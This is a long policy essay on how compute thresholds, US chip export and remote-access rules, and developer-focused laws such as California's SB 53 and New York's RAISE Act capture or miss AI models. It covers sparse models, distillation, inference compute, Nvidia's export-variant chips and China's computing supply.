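Sparse models have low training-compute totals for their size because the compute formula counts only the parameters used for each token. Their parameters are divided into groups called experts, and a small component picks a few experts to process each token.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

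6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold. In a table from Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which uses all its parameters for every token, scores 129, though it was trained with more than eleven times as much compute.

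DeepSeek kept improving the same design, and by December 2025 its V3.2 model had reached 146 with an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. That was a gain of 13 points for about a quarter more compute. For comparison, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is roughly 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that several leading sparse models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also used between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

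These models sit just under the threshold, but this looks like a blind spot in the rule rather than deliberate avoidance by developers. Sparse models cost less to train and run, and Chinese developers had limited access to advanced chips, so they had strong reasons to build them regardless of the threshold. OpenAI could hardly have escaped the stricter tier with gpt-oss-120b, since it already had larger models on the market.

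The same table gives a rough idea of how long the EU's threshold stays ahead of smaller models:

| Model that reached the score | Score and release | Model below 10^25 FLOP that matched it | Score and release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130, June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 133, December 2024 | 6 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 143, December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 146, July 2025 | 7 months |
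| o3 (OpenAI) | 147, April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 148, January 2026 | 9 months |

Three cases are too few to show a trend, and the scores have wide margins of error. OpenAI has not published the training compute of o1 or o3. The lags could be shorter if a smaller model that Epoch AI has not scored reached the same score sooner. They could also be longer, since OpenAI announced o3 four months before releasing it.

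Benchmarks probably make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that models with published weights trail the best closed ones by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Epoch AI puts the average gap for 2026 at four months. It has no compute estimate for some of the newest open models, such as Kimi K2.6, so it is unclear whether they are still below 10^25 FLOP.

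Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 would cover every sparse model named here, along with many older and weaker models. A drafter could instead count all of a model's parameters, both active and idle, but this would no longer measure compute and would overstate the capability of models with many rarely used experts. The EU AI Act lists parameter count among the criteria for designating a model individually. That seems a better use for it, provided that officials use their power to designate models.

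### Distillation

In distillation, a developer has a strong model (the teacher) produce answers and trains another model (the student) to imitate them. The student needs less training compute because it learns from worked solutions and skips much of the compute-intensive learning that the teacher had to do. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Ho cites it to show how much compute distillation can save, though all language models were tiny by today's standards when DistilBERT was made.

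Under the EU's counting rules, a student's total includes the generation of private synthetic data but not the teacher's own training. Suppose a company used 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher with 200 billion active parameters. The teacher then writes a trillion tokens, at about two operations per active parameter for each:

2 × (200 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

If training the student takes 5 × 10^24, its total is 5.4 × 10^24, well below the threshold. If the company also had to count the teacher's training, the total would be over 10^26.

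There are decent reasons for the exclusion. One teacher model may have hundreds of students, most of them small models that translate menus or sort email. If the teacher's full compute counted toward each student's total, all of them would enter the stricter tier. A student's developer may also have bought the answers from another company and not know how much compute went into the model that generated them.

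New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models directly. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as it passed in June 2025, counted a model as a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute to train. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost over $5 million. The bill on the New York State Senate's website defined distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities.

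The $5 million floor excluded the menu translators. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40 percent utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have applied to student models trained with roughly as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 or more. But as computing gets cheaper and students need less of it, more of the capable students would have cost under $5 million. The definition was also ambiguous. "Supervised learning" might not cover a student that learns by trial and error while the teacher grades it, and somebody would have had to judge when two models' capabilities were "similar".

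Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the distillation clause and the $100 million condition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law now uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, but a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training compute exceeds that threshold. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

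Dropping the clause matters less when a company distils its own frontier model, because the teacher crosses the threshold first and officials can learn from its tests what a student might be able to do. One commenter on Scher's post similarly argued that cheap distillation has less dire consequences for governance because a large model has to exist beforehand. This helps a regulator who wants early warning, but it puts no duties on the student's developer, which may be a different company in a different country. Distillation also comes closest of these techniques to evasion, since a company could train a large teacher, keep it in-house, and sell only students that no model rule covers.

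### Running a model for longer

Companies can also improve a model's performance after training, without increasing its training compute. They can let it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, have it try many times and keep the best result, or have several copies work together as agents. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in one attempt out of ten. If it makes 20 attempts and a test program picks out any that work, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. Repeated attempts help most when answers are easy to check, as with code, and much less with something like a business strategy.

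*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes obligations based on inference compute. It suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 when the model can reason at length and try repeatedly. This hundredfold reduction is hypothetical and probably varies a great deal between tasks.

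Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a 2025 analysis that found reasoning models to be as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. But part of that gain comes from reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to use extra time to reason and counts as training compute under both EU and American rules. Extra computation during use adds less when a model already reasons at length. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation on each answer, and in Epoch AI's table GPT-5.5 Pro scores only about one point higher than GPT-5.5. These scores average many benchmarks, so they could hide bigger gains on the hardest problems, which matter most for dangerous capabilities.

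Adding agents also has limits. A July 2026 report listed on the same Epoch AI page argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work may hold back even millions of automated researchers. A thousand copies of an agent can search a thousand programs for flaws in parallel, but they can't finish a twenty-step task a thousand times faster if each step depends on the one before.

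A separate threshold for inference compute would be a poor fix because total inference mostly reflects how widely a model is used. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, mostly for ordinary tasks such as homework and recipes, the model would perform 7.4 × 10^22 operations daily and exceed DeepSeek-V3's entire training compute in about 45 days. A criminal who had the same model make a thousand long attempts at one dangerous task would use a hundred-thousandth of a single day's total.

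It would be more useful to require testers to give a model plenty of inference compute before anyone declares it safe, and to repeat the tests later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year, so a score that cost $10,000 to reach during a test might cost a user $1,000 to $2,000 a year later. However, models below the threshold do not have to be tested at all.

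Training-compute thresholds don't count inference, but most heavy inference isn't evasion, since companies openly advertise it. It would be evasion if a company deliberately trained a model to just under the threshold and made up the lost capability by running it longer.

### Small specialised models

Efficiency, sparsity and distillation all reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities, but a specialized model with one dangerous ability may need little compute to begin with. The main worry is biology, where a model trained on DNA or protein sequences can predict how a change in a sequence affects an organism. This helps researchers develop vaccines, but it might also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

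In 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which makes it one of the largest training runs in biology but is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. The Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models probably doesn't cover Evo 2 either, because it outputs DNA rather than language, images or video. Biden's executive order, which set a lower threshold for biological data, would have covered it.

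Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution. Including them would have left the operation count almost the same but might have made the risk quite different. For models like this, compute is a poor proxy for risk even when the threshold is low. A legislator could instead require developers to give notice when they train on more than a fixed amount of data about dangerous pathogens. Developers couldn't avoid that rule by adding ordinary text to the training data, as they could with the word "primarily" in Biden's order.

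Nobody has to evade anything for specialised models to fall outside a compute rule. The rule's authors had general models in mind.

### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Critics of compute thresholds have cited most of these facts. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

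Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules in the EU and the United States assumed developers improve models mainly by making the initial training run bigger. This assumption was convenient for regulators because they could watch a few rich companies and roughly predict what a larger run would produce. In early 2025, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their biggest runs, and some researchers thought that good training text was running out. If progress came from reasoning and other techniques instead, Caputo expected more companies to reach the frontier, and by more varied routes. He also doubted that the EU AI Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" could cover the new methods.

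Later developments have answered part of this. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which stretches the phrase considerably. Large runs have also continued, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that the largest have likely passed 10^26 FLOP. But Caputo was right that a training threshold can't measure what happens when people run the model, and the followers in the lag table are the kind of varied competitors he predicted.

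Others would look at how people use models instead of measuring the models. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare a large Ford pickup driven at 10 miles per hour by careful drivers with small Fiats driven at 90 by teenagers. The Fiats are more dangerous, but a rule based on weight or horsepower would single out the pickup. They want regulators to examine whether a model's training data suits its intended use. For example, a model trained on North American hospital records may do badly in a rural African clinic, however much compute was used to train it.

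This argument is good for biased or unreliable software, which can do harm at any size. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, because no developer lists making bioweapons as an intended use of a chatbot. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute may still be useful as a trigger for closer scrutiny, which is close to what defenders of compute thresholds say.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, defends a two-stage system in which developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and regulators restrict only the models found to have them. Testing every new model would burden start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that couldn't plausibly be dangerous. Other filters, such as the number of users, often can't be applied until after release. If the models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, officials can raise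 it.

A first filter can afford to catch some harmless models, because the tests will clear them. It can't afford to miss dangerous ones, since nobody looks at them again. The objections to compute thresholds therefore differ in how much damage they do:

| Objection | Compute as the only test | Compute as a first filter |
|---|---|---|
| Some large models are harmless | Defeated | Survives, at the cost of some unnecessary tests |
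| Many harms depend on context | Defeated for those harms | Survives if other rules cover them |
| Smaller models catch up within months | Defeated | Survives as an early warning, but misses the followers |
| Models do more when run for longer | Defeated | Weakened, since testers can allow for it only above the line |
| Narrow models can be dangerous at small scale | Defeated | Defeated, unless they have a threshold of their own |
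| The most capable model may be below the line | Defeated | Defeated |

The last objection is the most serious, because the defence depends on the leading models also being the ones with the most training compute. That was largely true when Transformer published its article. But in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of every earlier model in its table. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 138, and less than a seventh of the figure for xAI's Grok 4, which scored 147. If that estimate is right, the highest-scoring model at the time was under the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, while two lower-scoring models were over it.

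Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and one case doesn't end the correlation between compute and capability. Its researchers explained that OpenAI had concentrated on further training of a smaller model, and they expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. GPT-5 was also well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The case is stronger evidence against a threshold set close to the largest training runs than against thresholds in general, and it is a reason to be wary of the proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. A lower threshold would cover more models, although perhaps fewer than its critics fear. Epoch AI forecast only about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, but over 200 by 2030.

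Whether the catching-up objection defeats a compute threshold depends on what officials do with the warning. Suppose tests show that a new model can help an amateur attack a power grid. Judging by the lags so far, officials would have roughly six to nine months before a model below 10^25 could do the same, and perhaps somewhat longer if benchmarks overstate what those models can do. That may be enough time to patch the grid's software, but probably not to replace its equipment. If society can't prepare for a harm in that time, the filter also has to cover the models that catch up later.

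Transformer suggests covering any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold, an approach borrowed from versions of California's SB 1047. It calls this "a bit of a fudge". The EU's power to designate individual models works in much the same way. Both depend on someone noticing the smaller model, so a regulator might also ask developers below the threshold to report a few standard benchmark scores, which costs much less than a full test for dangerous capabilities. A developer could make its model underperform on purpose, but a company that sells a model usually wants to publish its best scores.

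## Regulating chips and rented computing power

Developers need chips whether their models fall above or below a compute threshold, so a government can control the supply of computing power instead of regulating models. The United States has done this since October 2022 by requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. American officials have a narrower aim than the EU. They want to hold back China's armed forces and AI companies, and the controls put no duty on an American company that trains a dangerous model at home.

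### A fast chip with a slow connection

Like the missile regime's limits, the American chip definitions are based on properties that the exporter's engineers can measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, began with two measurements and required a licence only for chips that reached the limit on both.

One limit, set at 4,800, applied to processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip does per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Many chips can do twice as many operations if each number has half as many bits, so multiplying by bit length gives both modes the same score. The other limit, 600 gigabytes per second, applied to interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, and a slow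 connection leaves them idle until data arrives.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard AI chip, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect that ran at 400 gigabytes per second, and needed no licence. Nvidia also slowed the interconnect of its next chip, the H100, to make the H800.

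Nvidia's H800 comes close to pure evasion of the export rules, since the company kept the chip's full arithmetic speed and reduced only the speed of the connection between chips. The slower connection was a real handicap, but good engineers could work around much of it, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The bureau rewrote the test a year later, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped interconnect speed and kept processing performance under a new name, total processing performance (TPP):

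TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps that a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. Somewhat simplified, a data-centre chip needed a licence for China if it met any of these tests:

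- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The A800 performs 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its processor measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.0. The A800 therefore meets all three tests, and its slow interconnect no longer exempts it.

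The density measure is meant to stop manufacturers from avoiding the rule by splitting a large chip into several small ones. If Nvidia had cut the A800 into thirds and sold them separately, each would have had a TPP of only 1,664, but the third test would still have applied because the density would have remained 6.0. A quarter of an A800, with a TPP of 1,248, would have been exempt. The drafters needed a minimum TPP to avoid requiring licenses for the processors in phones.

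The new test also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games. The card has a TPP of about 5,300, so it needed permission. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the second test's threshold, and its density of 2.9 is 0.3 below the third's.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
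|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |

The H20 was less of a workaround than the A800. It has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, so a company would need far more H20s to train the same model, and to that extent the rule worked. But the H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 does, and the 2023 test didn't measure memory speed. During inference, when a model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast the model runs. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for inference, at a time when reasoning models were making inference more valuable.

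In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 and other chips with similar memory or interconnect speed needed a licence after all. That summer it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP.

The resulting rule, in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, kept the definition of a controlled chip but changed how officials treat applications. They had presumed they would refuse licences for China, but now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, so, as with the MQ-9 drone, the government changed its policy on existing products. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so it looks as though officials chose the products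 first and then set the limits to fit them, whereas Nvidia had designed the A800 to fit existing limits.

The exporter also can't ship more than half as many units of a product to China as it ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that most of these chips are made abroad, so they would presumably have to enter the country for testing and incur a 25 percent tariff.

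The volume condition can still allow large sales. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000. With that many chips, a limit on each chip's performance does little to limit a country's total computing power. Payload limits on small drones had the same problem.

### Where the buyer comes from

At first, whether a chip needed a licence depended mainly on where it was going. A Chinese company could have avoided the requirement by buying the chip for a subsidiary in another country, so since November 2023 it has also covered buyers whose parent company is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that the wider requirement still applied, after its handling of a later rule had left doubts, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered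 entities* (2026).

The controls on chip sales left renting open. A developer in Beijing could legally send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on Nvidia's best chips, and download the finished parameters, without buying a chip or bringing one into China. The bureau had issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2009 opinion was not written with language models in mind, but once the chip controls arrived, renting became the obvious way round them.

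### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of this gap. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment on it. Under an executive order, its text uses "super intelligence" where older rules used "artificial intelligence". The new term makes no practical difference because the rule still covers only the chips on the existing control list.

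A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule applies worldwide. It also covers a later change of use, so an operator that bought its chips to serve German customers needs a licence before using them to serve large Chinese customers. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

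"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by the H100's TPP gives the equivalent in chips:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This threshold applies to computing speed, whereas those in the EU and California apply to the total number of operations, so a customer below it can do more computation the longer it rents. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. They would need about four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, 13 months to reach the EU's 10^25 and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore hinders frontier training runs but still allows customers to train quite capable smaller models.

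The drafters expected operators to divide a large contract among several buildings, so the threshold applies to "linked data centers" as well as single ones. Linked data centers are facilities that share resources and balance work as one. Unlinked sites count separately, which is reasonable because training one model across them is slow and awkward. Inference, the work of answering users' questions, is easy to divide among unlinked sites, so the rule will probably hinder large-scale training more than inference.

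The bureau also wants to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk that somebody will divert them. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. If two operators built identical data centres in Johor, only the one without an American parent would need a licence to bring in its chips.

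One exemption makes regulating hardware less simple. The remote-access requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. This avoids overreach, because recommending videos poses little threat to American security. But ByteDance runs both a video app that depends on recommendations and Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, and the same chips can run either. An operator that rents chips to such a company has to know what they are computing. The contract may describe the use, but the operator can't confirm it from the hardware. The exemption therefore depends on intended purpose, and has the same weakness as the intended-purpose test in the EU AI Act.

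Officials will decide applications to supply remote computing power case by case. Under the January rule, they apply a presumption of refusal when a Chinese company wants to buy such chips for its own data centre abroad. The rules are still more lenient on renting than on buying, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as aligning remote access with controls on physical shipment.

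### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China had access to computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s and would have 8.8 million in 2027. It expected the part rented abroad to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, or from roughly a fifth of the total to a third. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed these figures from the South China Morning Post. The institute wants tighter controls. It made the forecast before the new rule, so the 2.8 million is best read as an estimate of what might have happened without the rule.

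In the same forecast, American-designed chips make up about 65 percent of China's 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents. Even if every rented chip is American-designed and the new rule stopped all renting, about half of that supply, 2.9 million, would remain from legal imports and smuggling.

News reports suggest that demand for rented chips stayed strong as the new rules approached. Three unnamed people told Reuters on 12 November that Chinese firms were trying to secure overseas capacity before the rules tightened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the British company Nscale has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including one under which Tencent will use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia (AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals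 with Chinese firms* (2026)). Those chips are equivalent to about 15,000 H100s, roughly twenty times the new threshold, so the deal would almost certainly need a licence unless Tencent uses them only for recommendations.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. This shows that restricted chips still get through, but the high price suggests that too few do to meet demand, which is about the most an export control can achieve.

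Chinese manufacturers are the other source of supply. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. They find that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and calculated that four buildings, three of which were running, could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. From the buildings' opening dates and Huawei's sales at the time, they inferred that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equal to 81,000 H100s,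 with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate for Horinger, and about eight times as much as the upper end of the interval.

A shortage of chips, rather than electricity, seems to explain China's gap with the United States in computing power for AI. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the power capacity of all data centres at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead in computing power for AI training at about 16 to one. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes data centres that do ordinary office work.

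It is unclear whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI as much as Chinese computing. The institute estimates that the best Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months, a small gap given China's 16-fold disadvantage in computing power. It attributes much of China's success in keeping up to distillation. Supporters of the controls can reply that Chinese developers might have caught up over the past four years without them, though this can't be tested.

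### Why chips are tempting to regulate

The definitions kept changing, but chips remained attractive as a unit to regulate because they are physical objects with serial numbers that someone has to make, ship, house and cool. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those, and three companies supply almost all of the special memory they need. An official who wants to count the chips can start with a handful of sales records, but no such list is possible for models or uses.

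Redesigning a chip also takes longer than rewording a product description. Nvidia responded to each rule quickly by the standards of its industry, but its customers lost some performance with each redesign, and a great deal with the H20. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so buyers have to keep buying new ones, and a government can correct a mistake in one rule before the next generation ships.

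Counting from outside is much rougher. The highest estimate for Horinger is nearly four times the lowest, even though trained analysts studied high-resolution images and the site's owner publishes a good deal about its servers. A regulator would also want sales records and customer checks, like those in the November rule, and could use satellites to spot large sites that nobody had reported.

### Finished models and the 2025 rule on weights

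Chip controls treat medical and military users alike, and they do not remove models that already exist. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. A server with eight H20 chips has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the model. If the server's owner lost every other AI chip, they would still have the model, and anyone could make another copy.

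In the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended chip licensing to the whole world and added the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to the list of controlled goods. Sending those weights to most countries would have required a licence, much like sending a chip.

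The control also applied to rented computers. Otherwise, a foreign customer could have trained a model in an American data centre and taken its weights abroad. According to *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud companies were in some cases supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export its model and, if so, to apply for a licence.

The rule had to exclude published weights, but this meant that a developer could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights, which increases the number of people who can misuse the model. The rule also sensibly exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because controlling them would have achieved nothing. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have narrowed the control.

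The control would have been harder to enforce than chip controls, because customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but a file can be sent abroad in minutes while the sender keeps the original. It would have mattered mainly for companies that wanted to obey it, which would have had to ask who could access their most valuable files. A security requirement could have achieved much of that directly.

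Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how well it would work. The entry for model weights remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the remote-access rule deleted it.

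## Regulating the developer instead of the model

Chip controls place no duty on a company that obtains its chips lawfully and then uses them carelessly. In a July 2025 paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating such companies directly. Their proposal covers only frontier AI, which they think five to ten American firms develop. They don't consider narrow programs, such as those that process insurance claims.

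### Risks that no single model contains

The main argument for regulating developers is that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It might also quietly abolish the internal checks that were supposed to prevent both. A law that only required companies to test their models would address none of these risks.

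Harm can also come from two models that are each fairly safe alone. Suppose a company removes dangerous biological knowledge from its most capable agent but keeps an older, weaker model that still has it. Evaluators who test the models separately might approve both, but an employee could connect them so that the agent can get the missing knowledge from the older model. A model's hidden flaws may also affect systems that the original tests never covered if the company's staff use it to train the next model or to watch for intruders.

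Rules for individual models also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, yet it probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The list of leading companies changes much more slowly than the list of leading models.

A company-based rule can also avoid having to define when a changed model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies found in its models. Between reports, it would disclose major decisions that might greatly increase capability or risk, whether it called them a release, an update or a new training method. Someone would still have to judge which decisions are major, but they would be assessing danger rather than whether a model counts as new.

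### Banks, pills and a $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks. Regulators supervise banks and insurers as whole institutions, because a failure in a firm's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. American law regulates medicines product by product instead. Developing a drug takes years, and a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

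The comparison works well for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, since the developer can loosen its filters or let a thief take its parameters at any time. It works less well for an open-weight model, which, once downloaded, is more like the pill.

The paper's sample trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Only research aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks counts toward the threshold. Because the trigger includes planned spending, the duties can begin before a company's first large model exists. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and the paper takes no position on whether the duties should be as light as disclosure or as heavy as the licensing of nuclear power plants.

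A billion dollars is a high spending threshold. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip and 40 percent utilisation, the 10^26 operations in the American compute threshold cost about $140 million. A company with a small staff could therefore train a model at that compute threshold and still spend far less than a billion dollars.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The state laws combine both units. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

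According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. The March 2026 amendments replaced this spending test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

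The change matters for companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. A start-up with no customers that has spent $800 million training frontier models would have been a large developer under New York's first version. Under the final version it is only a frontier developer, as it is in California. It must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to publish and follow a detailed safety framework, as larger companies do.

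New York did adopt one feature of bank supervision. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The statement names the company's main owners and contacts, and the company pays a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, a trivial amount for a company of that size.

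| Rule | Model that brings a company in | What triggers the heavier duties | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | Over $1 billion of AI research spending | Last calendar year, or planned for this one |
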